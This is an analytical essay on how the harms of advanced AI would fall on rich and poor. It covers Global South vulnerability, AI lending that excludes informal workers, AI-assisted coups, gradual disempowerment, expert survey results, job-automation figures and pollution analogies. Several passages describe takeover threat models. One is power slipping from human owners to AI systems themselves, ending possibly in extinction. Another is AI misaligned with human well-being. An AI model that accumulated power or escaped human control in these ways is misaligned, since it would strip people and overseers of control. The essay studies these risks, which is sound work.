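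Abungu and colleagues have somewhat better evidence on culture. Language models learn from internet text, which overrepresents rich countries, and then from people who rate the models' answers. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo gave much more secular answers than GPT-3, a change one study attributed to this second stage. Abungu and colleagues think retraining a model on local text would change little, because it is hard to alter what a model has learned to treat as wrong. They expect the problem to grow as businesses and governments adopt AI throughout their work.

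They name two further dangers to poorer countries: a loss of export income if foreign companies automate the work they now outsource, and mass death, possibly extinction, from AI whose goals conflict with human well-being. Extinction would kill people in rich countries too, but they consider mass death in the Global South particularly unjust because rich countries build the technology and get most of the benefit. This inequality is about who causes the danger and who profits from it, so it would remain even if everyone had the same chance of dying.

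A poor country can do little about any of this with its own laws. People can reach a banned AI service through a virtual private network, which hides where they are, and the data centers that run the service may be in another country. Abungu and colleagues knew of no regulator in the Global South that had investigated AI use in its own society by the end of 2024. They therefore want these countries to press AI companies and rich governments while the technology is still in development.

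Abungu and colleagues argue mostly from vulnerability, but people who are more vulnerable to a hazard may be less exposed to it. Farmers who sell their crops for cash can't lose a bank account to an AI-assisted hacker. An AI failure would do more harm in a city that runs its power, water and payments through AI than in a village without these systems. Abungu and colleagues also don't compare the harm they expect in the Global South with the harm the same AI would do in the North. They give good reasons to think that war and repression would be worse where institutions are weak, but they can't say how much worse. Differences within the South, between countries as different as Chile and Sudan, could be larger than the average difference between North and South.

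### The invisibility hypothesis

Being out of AI's reach could also become a disadvantage in itself. Lechuga López and Lara (2026), in *The Invisibility Hypothesis*, suggest how this could happen to informal workers and small producers, who make up much of the workforce in the Global South. They call a person "machine-legible" if he or she has a stable identity on record, payments that a computer can trace, and work that it can measure and compare. A person without these is economically invisible. The process they describe has five steps:

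1. Banks, insurers, large buyers and governments leave more and more of their decisions to AI.
2. The AI has to base its decisions on information that it can verify, so it favors people who are machine-legible.
3. It refuses credit, contracts, insurance or public benefits to people whose work leaves no such trail.
4. Those people then do less business of the kind that leaves a record.
5. Their next application looks even weaker, and the AI refuses it too.

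Two tailors might sew equally well, but one takes payment by card and the other in cash. A lender's AI approves the tailor with card payments, who buys a second machine, wins an order from a chain of shops and can show that contract to the next lender. The other tailor has nothing new to show. After a few years, the difference in how their customers paid has led to a large gap between them.

This can happen even if nobody dislikes the second tailor and no machine can do the sewing. Lechuga López and Lara stress that exclusion can come well before automation, while the work is still useful to the neighbors who pay for it. They even expect AI to replace some office workers before manual workers, because office work is already in a form computers can handle. A good digital record may therefore protect people's access to loans while making their jobs easier to automate.

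Households in some countries leave few or no digital records. According to a 2018 World Economic Forum report cited by Jecker and colleagues, the average American household could generate a piece of digital data every six seconds. The average household in Mozambique, where about 90 percent of people had no internet access, generated none.

In the best of the three futures that Lechuga López and Lara describe, expert knowledge becomes so cheap that it no longer matters where a person is born. A child in a remote village gets the same diagnosis and teaching as a child in a rich city, and governments use AI to allocate money openly, which leaves less room for corruption. Poor countries would not have to spend decades industrializing first. This is a serious possibility, since a shortage of doctors, teachers and engineers helps keep poor countries poor, and AI could supply some of their expertise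 at very low cost.

But knowledge is only part of what people need. Lechuga López and Lara point out that an AI might design an ideal farming policy for a government that can't carry it out. Similarly, a correct diagnosis is of limited use to a patient whose clinic has no drugs or electricity.

In the worst future Lechuga López and Lara describe, the world economy no longer needs most people. Colonial rulers exploited the people they conquered but needed them to work, and workers can strike or rebel. If AI did the work, the owners of the technology might want a poor country's land and minerals but have no use for its people. Lechuga López and Lara think a middle course is most likely, in which people and companies with money gain most while informal workers slowly lose access to credit, insurance and public programs.

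They expect the divide to be more between classes than between countries. A wealthy family in Lagos or Lima, with capital and contacts abroad, would probably stay connected to the AI economy, while the poorest people in the same city would drop out of it. If so, comparisons between rich and poor countries would hide much of the harm.

All of this is a hypothesis. Lechuga López and Lara present world maps of income, corruption and population, but no data on whether AI lenders refuse informal workers more often than human lenders did, or on what happens to those workers afterwards. To find out whether the feedback exists and how strong it is, researchers would need to compare people who were equally likely to repay but had different amounts of paperwork, and then check whether a refusal led to fewer records a year later.

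AI could also make it easier for people without paperwork to borrow. Human bank managers turn them down too, and AI might be better at finding other evidence, such as mobile phone payments or photographs of a shop's stock. A lender that learned to assess cash businesses would gain millions of customers whom its rivals ignored. Competition might then lead lenders to consider the second tailor, at least where lending to tailors is profitable.

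Being recorded in data also carries dangers, which Abungu and colleagues describe. The records that help a street trader get a loan could help a dictator find out who attended a protest. In a country with weak courts, poor people might have to choose between going without bank loans and leaving records that the police can use to track them.

### Where AI-assisted coups might come first

Some people who worry about power concentration think it, too, will reach poorer countries first. They expect small groups to use AI to seize power sooner in countries that buy the best AI from abroad than in the United States or China, where companies build it.

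One argument for this view is that AI companies follow the laws and politics of their own country. A company might train its model to refuse any help with a coup in Washington but take much less care over a coup elsewhere. A country that runs its army, ministries and economy on foreign AI may also be unable to change what the AI does or replace it. Foreign governments might back a takeover in return for minerals, market access or diplomatic support.

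Foreign companies have played such a part before. The land holdings of United Fruit, an American company, helped bring about the 1954 coup in Guatemala. More recently, technicians from the Chinese company Huawei reportedly helped the governments of Uganda and Zambia track opposition leaders. Once the methods have worked in a weak state, others could use them in a strong one, so on this view the rest of the world should treat what happens in poorer countries as a warning.

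The precedents show that foreign technology and money can help people take or keep power in weak states, but not that AI-assisted coups will start there. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups*, a summary of a 2025 report by a research group, names the leaders of the most advanced AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the most likely plotters, and warns that such coups could happen even in established democracies. The leaders of those projects work mostly in the United States and China. They would have the strongest systems first, and the countries they work in would be the most valuable to control. A president who relied on a foreign company's AI would also face a risk that these project leaders would not, because the company could cut off the service halfway through the coup.

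Whether poorer or more powerful countries face the threat of an AI-assisted coup first may depend on how capable the AI must be. If a moderately capable system is enough to overcome weak courts and a small army, poorer countries are probably in more danger. If a coup requires a system far better than any on the market, the danger begins in the countries where companies build such systems. People without political influence would struggle to resist in both cases, but in a powerful country the plotters' first targets would include judges, generals and rival politicians.

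### Taking both kinds of risk seriously

In *AI and the falling sky*, Jecker and colleagues, who work mostly in bioethics, recommend a "wide-angle lens", by which they mean taking the possibility of extinction seriously alongside bias, false information, threats to privacy and other harms AI already causes. They also want societies to share the risks and benefits of AI fairly as they come to depend on it, with special attention to groups that have been worse off in the past.

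Jecker and colleagues are suspicious of how the debate has gone so far. Technology companies have a financial interest in AI and write much of the guidance on its ethics. A 2019 review of 84 such documents found none from Africa or South America. Jecker and colleagues also believe that talk of extinction draws attention away from immediate harms, but Hoes and Gilardi (2025) found that it did not in experiments with 10,800 people, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*.

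They apply the disaster researchers' formula to reducing the risk of extinction. A culture of safety in AI companies reduces the hazard, building safety into a system early reduces exposure, and preparing for crises reduces vulnerability. The formula also helps to show when the two causes overlap, though they don't use it to work out who would be hurt. A company that stops a dangerous model from getting out protects both rich and poor. Better hospitals in poor countries would save lives in an AI-made pandemic as well as an ordinary one, but they wouldn't protect anyone from an AI that took over the world.

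Jecker, Atuire and colleagues (2024) do not always give present and future risks equal weight. In *Beyond the robot apocalypse*, a blog post about the paper, they write that the remedy for discrimination and exploitation by AI is to work with the people left behind, and "not to direct our gaze to the distant future". This is sensible advice about discrimination, but it would be poor advice about extinction if advanced AI arrived within a few years, because the people left behind today would then face that danger in their lifetimes.

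Jecker and colleagues also propose that the response to AI should be proportionate to the responses to nuclear war, climate change and drug-resistant infections, on the assumption that these are at least as likely as AI to threaten humanity's existence. They call this assumption plausible but give no estimates to support it. If it is wrong, and AI is by far the most likely of these to kill everyone, a proportionate response would give extinction by AI far more weight than they do, including in countries that have no part in building it.

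## The case that AI creates new groups of losers

An accountant in Toronto can live comfortably without owning much. Her employer needs her work and her government needs her taxes, so both have reason to treat her well. Some people who worry about advanced AI think it could end both needs. They expect the main division to be between the few who control AI and everyone else, which would put the accountant in the same group as a farm laborer.

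*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people might slowly lose their influence over companies and governments, which keep replacing them with AI as it gets better and cheaper. This could happen without a sudden jump in AI's abilities or an AI that plots against people.

### Why the powerful need other people

People influence the economy and the state through deliberate acts, such as voting, striking or boycotting a company, and also just by being necessary. Kulveit and colleagues think the second kind of influence may matter more, and that people overlook it because no one has ever lived without it. This influence depends on four things that rulers and owners have needed from other people.

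The first group is people who work for a living. For more than a century, about 60 percent of US national income has gone to pay for labor, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the economy. People can buy coffee because someone pays them to work. If AI did the work for less, the money would go to the owners of AI, and companies would have less reason to make what ordinary people want. Workers would also lose the bargaining power that strikes give them.

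A government that depends on taxing its citizens' earnings has a reason to educate them and give them some say. The sociologist Charles Tilly argued that this dependence helped make states more responsive. Political scientists call a country that depends on other revenue, usually from oil, a rentier state. Its rulers can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite without bargaining with anyone else. A government that got most of its revenue from AI companies might come to resemble a rentier state.

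Even a harsh government relies on most people to obey most laws without being forced. If too many stop obeying, it faces protests it may be unable to control. AI surveillance could help it find the organizers before a protest began, so it would depend less on people's consent.

Finally, rulers need soldiers and police to obey them, so they can't treat the families of recruits too badly. Replacing these forces with autonomous weapons would weaken this check in any country, even one with strong courts.

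Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to push companies and governments to stop relying on people. A company that had a person check every decision would lose customers to faster rivals, and a government that kept a human army might fear a neighbor that had automated its own. Employers and students would also stop investing in skills they expected AI to take over, so people would become less useful even before AI could replace them. Wages might be a poor warning of this, because in a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues adapt from earlier simulations, wages rise at first and then collapse before AI can do every task.

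Taxing AI companies to pay everyone an income would replace lost wages, but people would then depend on a state that no longer needed their labor or taxes. Kulveit and colleagues say that no one has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping people from gradually losing influence.

### Who would end up with the power

People who worry about power concentration expect a small group of humans to gain control, such as the owners of AI companies or a head of state with an automated army. A coup would be the quick way to do this. Kulveit and colleagues think much of the power might instead pass to the AI systems themselves, because they would make too many decisions, too quickly, for any owner to follow. The owners would then lose control along with everyone else, a process that Kulveit and colleagues think could plausibly end in human extinction. This scenario has no human winners, so it belongs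 with the claim that AI endangers everyone.

They also distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than they are today but have little say over what the economy produces or what the government does. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to get food and energy because AI businesses outbid them for land, electricity and raw materials.

Relative disempowerment could hurt well-off people more, because a senior civil servant has more influence to lose than a laborer whom no official ever listened to. But if food and fuel prices rose, the laborer would go hungry long before the civil servant.

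The argument has weak points. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of this scenario and a similar one, notes that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted AI progress. If progress stalled while AI still needed people for some essential tasks, those people might become more powerful, since the rest of the system would have to wait for them.

Being useful may also matter less than Kulveit and colleagues suggest. Pensioners seldom work or serve in the army, but rich democracies spend a lot on them, partly because they vote. Norway has remained a democracy despite its oil wealth, probably because it was one before it found oil. Institutions can therefore outlast the needs that produced them. But pensioners live among workers who expect to grow old, and Norway still taxes its workers. No modern state has governed a population it hardly needs.

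### What the Delphi study found

Saeri and colleagues surveyed 272 experts, who ranked users and the public as most vulnerable to AI's risks in a comparison that included the companies that build AI. The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions several times and see one another's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them. The survey covered 24 risks, from toxic content to AI that pursues its own goals. Apart from a question about their top concerns, the experts rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each risk.

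The survey divided the people and organizations involved with AI into seven kinds:

- developers of general-purpose AI
- developers of specialized AI
- deployers, which put AI into products and services
- infrastructure providers, which supply computing power or data
- governance actors, such as regulators and standards bodies
- users
- affected stakeholders, whom AI decisions affect indirectly, such as consumers and employees

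The experts rated how vulnerable each kind of actor was to each risk, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely). In the survey, vulnerability had two parts. Exposure was how far an actor's people, operations and assets interact with AI or depend on it, and sensitivity was how much harm the actor would suffer if the risk materialized.

Users and affected stakeholders got median ratings of 4 or 5 on nearly all the risks. Both kinds of developer typically got 3 or 4, mostly because they could face lawsuits, regulation and damage to their reputations. Infrastructure providers got 2 on most risks, though the experts thought them more vulnerable to environmental harm, cyberattacks and a few other dangers. The experts reached consensus on 81 percent of the pairings they rated "extremely vulnerable" but only 14 percent of those they rated "moderately vulnerable". Consensus required at least 90 percent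 of ratings to be within one point of the median.

The survey's respondents agreed that users are extremely vulnerable to power centralization, the survey's term for AI concentrating power and resources in a few hands. On average, they gave it an 18 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if governments and companies took no new precautions, and 11 percent if they took practical, cost-effective ones. Among the five risks respondents rated most severe, only dangerous AI capabilities (21.5 percent) and weapons and cyberattacks (21 percent) scored higher. Respondents gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophe without new precautions. With precautions, five risks still met that threshold, including inequality and unemployment, and none of the 24 fell below 5 percent.

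One expert pointed out that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 each lost a year's pay, the loss would reach the survey's $100 billion threshold for a catastrophe, even if AI made society as a whole better off. The panel may be more worried than most experts, since some members nominated themselves, and specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher odds than skilled forecasters do.

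The study did not compare rich people with poor people. Its users include both a billionaire who asks a chatbot for advice and a student who does the same on a borrowed phone. "Affected stakeholder" covers both a banker whose firm rates staff by algorithm and a street trader refused a loan by an algorithm. Users are also likely to score high on exposure as the study defines it, because they interact with AI more than most people. Of the 211 experts whose region is known, two were from Africa and three from Latin America and the Caribbean, so few could speak from experience of poverty there.

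The results give some support to the idea of a divide between those who control AI and those who don't, but the divide isn't clear-cut. Companies that build the most powerful models got middling vulnerability ratings, not low ones. The infrastructure category includes both data sellers and owners of huge data centers, and the experts' comments suggest that these groups differ in how vulnerable they are.

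Ratings of whole industries better support the idea that AI creates new losers. The experts rated information, finance and national security as the most vulnerable sectors, and rated agriculture and hospitality lower because those sectors use less AI. Many people in the vulnerable sectors earn good salaries. But one expert who commented on inequality and unemployment put clerical workers and gig workers in the same top category of vulnerability, though gig workers have much less job security to lose.

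### Whose jobs AI can do

The best evidence that AI could harm people who are comfortable now comes from jobs. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) estimates that generative AI, which produces text, images and code, could automate 14.2 percent of jobs in high-income countries and 4.5 percent in low- and middle-income ones. The World Bank's *AI offers lifeline to developing economies in an era of weak growth* (2026) estimates that it could also make people more productive in another 18.7 percent of jobs in rich countries and 16.2 percent in poorer ones.

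Rich countries have more jobs at risk because they have more office work. The estimates come from scoring the tasks in 436 occupations by whether AI could do them. They therefore measure what is technically possible, and employers may take years to hand those tasks to AI or may never do so.

Hiring has started to change in the same direction. A study of 84 economies found that after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, employers in high-income countries advertised fewer of the jobs that AI can easily do. The fall in poorer countries was much smaller and could have been due to chance. In China, a middle-income country, the losses fell disproportionately on entry-level jobs, well-paid positions and highly educated workers, especially in larger and richer cities. Most of these workers would not have counted as disadvantaged before, though a graduate who can't find a first job might soon become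 so.

Early European evidence also suggests that owners gain at the expense of skilled workers. Each doubling of AI innovation in a region is associated with a fall of 0.2 to 0.5 percentage points in workers' share of income, which averages 52 percent. High- and medium-skill workers bear much of this loss, mainly through lower wages. The effect is small so far, but it fits Kulveit and colleagues' argument.

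More than half of the workers whose jobs AI could automate live in developing countries, even though a worker in a rich country is about three times as likely to have such a job. Developing countries have 80 percent of the world's workers, according to the World Bank's *AI's impact on jobs may be smaller in developing countries*. Out of every 1,000 workers in the world, then, about 800 live in developing countries, and 36 of them have jobs that AI could automate. Of the 200 in rich countries, 28 do.

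These figures describe generative AI, which does little manual work. Advanced AI would match skilled people at most tasks, and with suitable robots it could also do much of the work on farms and in factories. The World Bank modeled a future in which AI learns routine manual tasks and, by 2035, affects more than half of all jobs in low- and middle-income countries, either replacing workers or helping them.

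### Who can cope with losing a job

Suppose an accountant in Toronto and a call-center agent in Manila both lose their jobs to AI. The accountant probably has some savings and can claim unemployment insurance while she looks for work. The agent is less likely to have either, since few workers in developing countries have social insurance.

Retraining may not help much. Employers or the learners themselves pay for most mid-career training, so someone who has just lost a job may have no way to get it.

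In low-income and lower-middle-income countries, nearly 90 percent of people work in businesses with fewer than ten workers, which can rarely afford to train anyone for a different career.

Good jobs are also harder to replace where there are few of them. Egypt, Jordan and Morocco have built industries that sell office services abroad, and the World Bank considers them especially vulnerable. Some countries in their region have youth unemployment above 25 percent, much of it among educated people. In Kenya, finance, computing and professional services provided 2 percent of jobs but 19 percent of growth between 2006 and 2019.

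Call centers created many jobs in India and the Philippines. AI could reduce the number of these jobs by answering calls itself or by helping each agent answer more. In one study, customer support agents with an AI assistant handled 15 percent more work. At that rate, a company could answer the same number of calls with about 13 percent fewer agents. But lower costs might persuade companies to outsource more work, which would save some of the jobs.

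The evidence on outsourcing is mixed. According to the World Bank, outsourcing to developing countries on a large freelancing website dropped by 39 percent in 2025, particularly for work that AI can easily take over. Other studies found that AI increased outsourcing or had no measurable effect. Job advertisements in South Asia fell by only 1.6 percent after ChatGPT came out, but by about 20 percent in the white-collar occupations that AI could most easily take over. Multinational companies cut back more than local firms. Advertisements measure hiring, so these figures don't show how many call-center agents have lost their jobs.

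When a company replaces workers in Manila with software that runs in Texas, the Philippines loses their wages and the taxes on those wages. The United States can tax the AI company's profits and spend the money on its own unemployed. The Philippine government may get no share of those profits, so it would have less money just when more people needed help.

Poorer countries may also experience losses from AI before gains. Dawn's *Study highlights uneven global impact of generative artificial intelligence on jobs* (2026) describes research by the World Bank and the International Labour Organization on 135 countries with about two-thirds of the world's jobs. Workers whose jobs AI could automate tend to be online already, so it can displace them fairly quickly. Many of the workers it could help lack reliable internet access. The researchers call this "small buffer, big bottlenecks".

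Even people who have access to AI don't benefit equally. In Kenya, researchers gave small business owners an AI adviser on WhatsApp. Businesses that were already doing well improved, while struggling ones did worse. The struggling owners more often followed generic advice that didn't suit their business.

Few of the firms that the World Bank surveyed in the United States and six developing countries expected to cut jobs because they adopted AI. This is somewhat reassuring for their own staff, but less so for workers at outsourcing firms, whose jobs depend on decisions by clients abroad.

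### How new the losers would be

The case for new losers is partly right about who is exposed to job losses from AI in the next few years, but workers who are already disadvantaged will find it harder to recover from those losses. The average worker in a rich country is three times as likely as the average worker in a poorer country to have a job that AI could automate. The worker in the poorer country therefore faces the greater overall risk only if losing a job harms them more than three times as much.

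Hallegatte's formula for flood losses gives a rough comparison of how heavily a loss of income falls on richer and poorer workers. If the richer worker consumed about ten times as much as the poorer one, and both lost the same small share of their income for the same length of time, the loss would be three times as heavy for the poorer worker. A smaller gap in consumption would produce the same difference if the poorer worker also stayed unemployed for longer or had no insurance.

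A call-center agent in the Philippines has a job as easy to automate as many in Toronto, but much less to fall back on. Such workers are the most convincing example of a new group of losers. They are often well off by local standards and have the education that was supposed to protect them, so a comparison of rich and poor within the Philippines might not count them as disadvantaged.

Gradual disempowerment is more distinct because it could remove people's means of recovery. The accountant expects help after losing her job partly because her government needs taxpayers and voters. If it no longer needed them, her savings might last a few years, after which she could be in much the same position as the informal workers whom AI lenders may come to ignore. Her education and citizenship of a rich country would then protect her only as long as someone with power chose to respect them.

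This would require AI that could replace most people, including soldiers and officials, and a small group that kept control of it. If AI fell short of that, people would keep some bargaining power, and those with savings and strong institutions would recover first. If the small group also lost control, its members would need protection as much as the accountant would. In cases between these two, owning part of the AI or having a say in its use could matter more than current income. A well-paid surgeon with neither might be less secure than a poor person whose government held a large stake in AI companies and had to share the proceeds.

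## Who is harmed by pollution and climate change

Most claims about who advanced AI will hurt are forecasts, but pollution and climate change have hurt people for decades, so there are records of who suffered. Both dangers come from industries that made some people rich, and in both cases well-known writers predicted that the rich would not escape.

### Smog and the boomerang

The German sociologist Ulrich Beck made the most famous of these predictions in his book *Risk Society* (1986). In its opening chapter, he argued that industrial countries used to fight mainly over who got the wealth, but were starting to fight over who got the dangers that came with producing it, such as radiation, pesticides and dirty air. Beck thought these dangers would spread more evenly than wealth ("poverty is hierarchic, smog is democratic"), because a rich family can eat better than its poor neighbors but breathes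 the same air and drinks from the same water pipes.

Beck also described a "boomerang effect", in which risks sooner or later return to the people who produce them or profit from them. Farmers who use more and more chemicals damage their own soil. A rich country that moves its dangerous industries abroad gets the pesticides back in imported fruit, cocoa and tea. The effect can harm property as well as health, since land near a new power plant loses value whoever owns it. Beck's most extreme case was nuclear war, which would kill the attacker along with the victim.

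People who quote Beck's line about smog tend to leave out the previous page, where he wrote that "wealth accumulates at the top, risks at the bottom". He pointed out that cheap housing stands near factories and that people with money can buy safety. He also described an attraction between extreme poverty and extreme risk. His examples included the Indian city of Bhopal, where a toxic cloud from a chemical plant killed thousands of people in 1984, and Villa Parisi, a Brazilian slum of 15,000 people surrounded by heavy industry. Most children in Villa Parisi had asthma, bronchitis or other respiratory illnesses, and its supermarkets sold gas masks.

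Beck reconciled the two ideas by expecting the poor to be hit first and everyone else later, as the dangers grew and private escape routes closed. He described people who seemed safe as only "not-yet-affected". This makes his theory hard to refute, because a defender can always explain a gap in harm between rich and poor by saying that the danger hasn't reached the rich yet. But the theory does imply that the gap should narrow as a danger gets worse.

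Curran (2013), in *Risk society and the distribution of bads*, argued that the gap between rich and poor should widen as risks grow. In a city with clean air everywhere, for example, a rich family gains nothing for its health by choosing one district over another. If factories then fill half the city with smoke, homes in the clean half become expensive, and income determines who breathes clean air. Being richer than other people therefore becomes more valuable as danger increases. Curran thought Beck had missed this by treating risk as a single catastrophe for everyone, when most risks harm some people more than others. Mythen (2005), in *From 'Goods' to 'Bads'?*, had similarly objected that Beck treated nuclear accidents and other worst cases as typical of risk in general.

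In a 2013 reply, Beck objected that Curran considered only risks to individuals and overlooked systemic ones, which involve governments, science, companies and the media. He didn't insist that shared dangers make people equal, and he called class "too soft a category" for the inequality he saw in a world of global risks. Beck may be right that we can learn little from a list of who got ill about how a nuclear industry or a financial system endangers whole societies. But Curran's point about individuals still holds, and air pollution is a good test of it because researchers can measure what different people breathe.

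### Who breathes dirty air

*Global air pollution exposure and poverty* (Rentschler and Leonova, 2023) combines a population map and household surveys of poverty with a map, based on satellite data, of PM2.5, fine particles small enough to pass through the lungs into the blood. It covers 211 countries and territories, most of them divided into provinces or similar areas.

At first sight, their findings support Beck. About 7.3 billion people, or 94 percent of the world's population, breathe air with more than 5 micrograms of these particles per cubic meter, the limit the World Health Organization considers safe. Among people in extreme poverty, who live on less than $1.90 a day, the share is 93 percent, or 716 million out of 768 million.

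The picture changes for air with more than 35 micrograms, which Rentschler and Leonova call hazardous and which raises death rates by over 24 percent. About 2.8 billion people breathe it. Dividing Rentschler and Leonova's headcounts into income bands gives these approximate shares:

| Daily spending per person | People (millions) | Share breathing hazardous air |
|---|---|---|
| Under $1.90 | 768 | 36% |
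| $1.90 to $3.20 | 1,085 | 61% |
| $3.20 to $5.50 | 1,181 | 54% |
| Over $5.50 | about 4,700 | 26% |

The richest people are the least exposed to hazardous air, but the very poorest are less exposed than the people just above them, because many of the poorest live in countries with few factories, cars or power plants. Almost 99 percent of the people who breathe hazardous air live in middle-income countries, which have industry but often lack strict rules or clean technology. In lower-middle-income countries about 65 percent of people breathe such air, compared with 4 percent in low-income countries and 1 percent in high-income ones. A country can therefore become more polluted as it gets richer, until it is rich enough to clean up.

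These figures probably understate the inequality. Rentschler and Leonova knew the poverty rate of each province but not which of its residents were poor, so they had to assume that rich and poor people in a province breathe equally polluted air. If poor residents live closer to a steelworks than rich residents do, the study can't detect the difference in exposure. Beck had criticized the same kind of averaging in a German government report that called the population's exposure to lead harmless "on average". He wrote that if one man eats two apples and another eats none, they have eaten one each on average.

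The study also leaves out smoke inside the home, which kills about 2.3 million people a year, compared with more than 4 million for outdoor pollution. Most of the victims are poor, because poor families are more likely to cook and heat with wood, charcoal or kerosene. Monitors that people carry with them can measure indoor and outdoor exposure together. *Comparing human exposure to fine particulate matter in low and high-income countries*, a review of studies that used such monitors, reports a median of 18.9 micrograms for groups in high-income countries and 78 for groups in lower-middle-income and low-income ones. In poorer countries, exposure was typically higher in the countryside than in the cities. But the highest reading, 484 micrograms, came from non-smoking office workers in New Delhi in winter, who were exposed to the smog despite having good jobs by Indian standards.

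Even where rich and poor people breathe the same polluted air, it may harm the poor more. Poor people more often do heavy work outdoors, which makes them breathe in more particles, and they have worse access to doctors when they fall ill. Rentschler and Leonova cite research suggesting that the risk of infant death from air pollution is two to three times as high in India as in high-income countries.

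### Who causes it and who breathes it

Beck's boomerang is a claim about who causes the pollution as well as who breathes it. Tessum, Apte and colleagues (2019), in *Inequity in consumption of goods and services adds to racial–ethnic disparities*, tested something close to it in the United States. They traced fine particle pollution (PM2.5) to the goods and services whose production emits it, and then to the people who buy them, so that they could compare the exposure each racial–ethnic group's spending causes with the exposure that group suffers.

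Non-Hispanic white Americans breathe about 17 percent less pollution than their consumption causes. Black Americans breathe 56 percent more than theirs causes, and Hispanic Americans 63 percent more. About half of the disparity comes from differences in how much the groups consume, so these figures don't mean that Black Americans breathe 56 percent more pollution than white Americans do.

*A hyperlocal hybrid data fusion near-road PM2.5 and NO2 annual risk* estimates pollution block by block across the continental United States. It finds that minorities are exposed to 11 percent more fine particles (PM2.5) than white people, and 39 percent more nitrogen dioxide, a gas from engines and power plants. Fine particles can travel hundreds of kilometers and spread over whole regions, while nitrogen dioxide is concentrated near the road or chimney it came from. Exposure to nitrogen dioxide therefore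 depends more on where a family can afford, or is allowed, to live.

On these figures, the boomerang effect is real but partial. White Americans breathe 83 percent as much pollution as they cause, and the remaining 17 percent falls on other people. Their own exposure should still give them a considerable interest in cleaner air.

Income explains only part of who is harmed by pollution. *Industrial Pollution and Health in Louisiana*, a review of earlier research, reports that poorer American communities face more air pollution and are more likely to live close to industry, but that Black and Hispanic people breathe more fine particles (PM2.5) than white people even after researchers account for income. Neighborhoods that lenders once marked as bad risks, often because Black people lived there, still tend to have dirtier air. *PM2.5 polluters disproportionately and systemically affect people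 of color* (Tessum, Paolella and colleagues, 2021) found that nearly every major type of source contributes to the racial disparity, in both towns and the countryside and at every level of income, so it would be hard to remove by closing a few bad plants.

American air has also become much cleaner, so we can check Curran's prediction in reverse. If danger makes advantages more valuable, less danger should make them less valuable. *Inequity in consumption of goods and services* found that exposure to PM2.5 fell by about half between 2002 and 2015 for white, Black and Hispanic Americans alike. *Satellite data for environmental justice*, a review of American studies, supports the prediction if the gap between groups is measured in absolute terms, because that gap has generally shrunk. The relative gap has shrunk less, and in some studies it grew. The most exposed groups therefore had the largest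 absolute reductions in pollution, but they remained the most exposed.

### The neighbors of an AI data center

AI now adds to this pollution. Data centers used about 4.7 percent of American electricity in 2024 and could use between 9.5 and 15.3 percent by 2030. Connecting a large data center to the power grid can take years, so some developers generate their own electricity with gas turbines.

The best-studied case is Colossus 2, a data center owned by Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI. Its turbines are in Southaven, Mississippi, near Memphis, Tennessee. By July 2026 the company had installed 59 of them without federal clean air permits, according to Reuters' *Pollution from Musk’s unpermitted xAI power project hits hardest in Black communities* (2026). Mississippi regulators had let the turbines run as temporary, mobile equipment, which exempted them from the emission limits for power plants.

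Qiang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center*, used two satellites to measure nitrogen dioxide above the site. They compared each hour in 2026 with the same hour and date in the two previous years. From April to July, the amount within 5 kilometers of the turbines rose by about half relative to the surrounding area, the most unusual increase at any of 656 urban locations in the country. The turbines are almost certainly the cause. The increase grew as the company added more turbines, stretched downwind and was strongest when the wind was too weak to carry the gas away. Two nearby power plants could have caused it only if they had emitted about 75 times as much as they did.

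About 116,000 people live in the area with the largest increase. Of these, 76 percent are Black and 27 percent live below the federal poverty line, compared with 33 and 10 percent in the Mississippi county where the turbines stand, and 52 and 18 percent in the Tennessee county across the border. The area has no official nitrogen dioxide monitor, and the nearest recently active one is 25 kilometers away.

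Qiang and colleagues estimate that the turbines cause about 4.4 early deaths a year, or about 8.5 if they use newer research on how deadly fine particles are. These particles form as the exhaust drifts, so the deaths are spread much more widely than the nitrogen dioxide. Only half occur within about 150 kilometers, and the harm reaches people several states away. The estimate leaves out childhood asthma and other effects of breathing nitrogen dioxide itself, which would fall mostly on the poor Black neighborhoods near the turbines.

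Little of the harm returns to the people who could stop the pollution. Mississippi allowed the turbines, but only 18 percent of the deaths occur there. Exhaust filters called selective catalytic reduction would prevent most of the harm, and turbines without them produce 98 percent of the fleet's nitrogen oxides. Over 30 years, fitting the filters to new turbines would prevent damage worth about one and a half times what they cost. But if Mississippi counted only the damage to its own residents, the filters would not be worth the money. SpaceXAI has still faced some consequences, through the fights over permits and pollution that *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus* (Gaffney, 2026) describes.

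Southaven is an extreme case and a poor guide to the average data center, which takes its electricity from the grid. But *We Are the Last of the Forgotten* (Chow, 2025) had already linked the same company's data center in Memphis to surges of pollution in a historically Black part of the city. More such sites may follow, because the planned capacity of gas plants that would power data centers directly nearly doubled in the first half of 2026, to 189 gigawatts.

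### Lifeboats for the rich

Climate change looks more like a shared danger. Carbon dioxide mixes through the whole atmosphere, so nobody can move to a neighborhood with less of it. In his 2009 essay *The climate of history*, available from Eurozine, the historian Dipesh Chakrabarty argued that warming threatens conditions every human society depends on, whether capitalist or socialist. Farming, for example, began only after the last ice age, when temperatures settled into a range that suited grasses such as wheat and barley.

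Chakrabarty accepted that warming would worsen inequality and that some people would gain from it for a time. But he thought warming differed from an economic crisis, which the rich can usually escape. "There are no lifeboats here for the rich and the privileged," he wrote, citing the drought in Australia and recent fires in wealthy parts of California.

Malm and Hornborg (2014), in *The geology of mankind?*, disagreed with Chakrabarty. They objected to blaming the human species for a fossil-fuel economy that humankind as a whole neither created nor maintains. They also argued that the rich clearly do have lifeboats. Hurricane Katrina affected the Black and white neighborhoods of New Orleans differently, and a rising sea is a different problem for the Netherlands than for Bangladesh. Other critics took up Chakrabarty's own example of the California fires. A household with insurance, a fireproofed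 home and a car to escape in will probably fare better in a fire than one without them.

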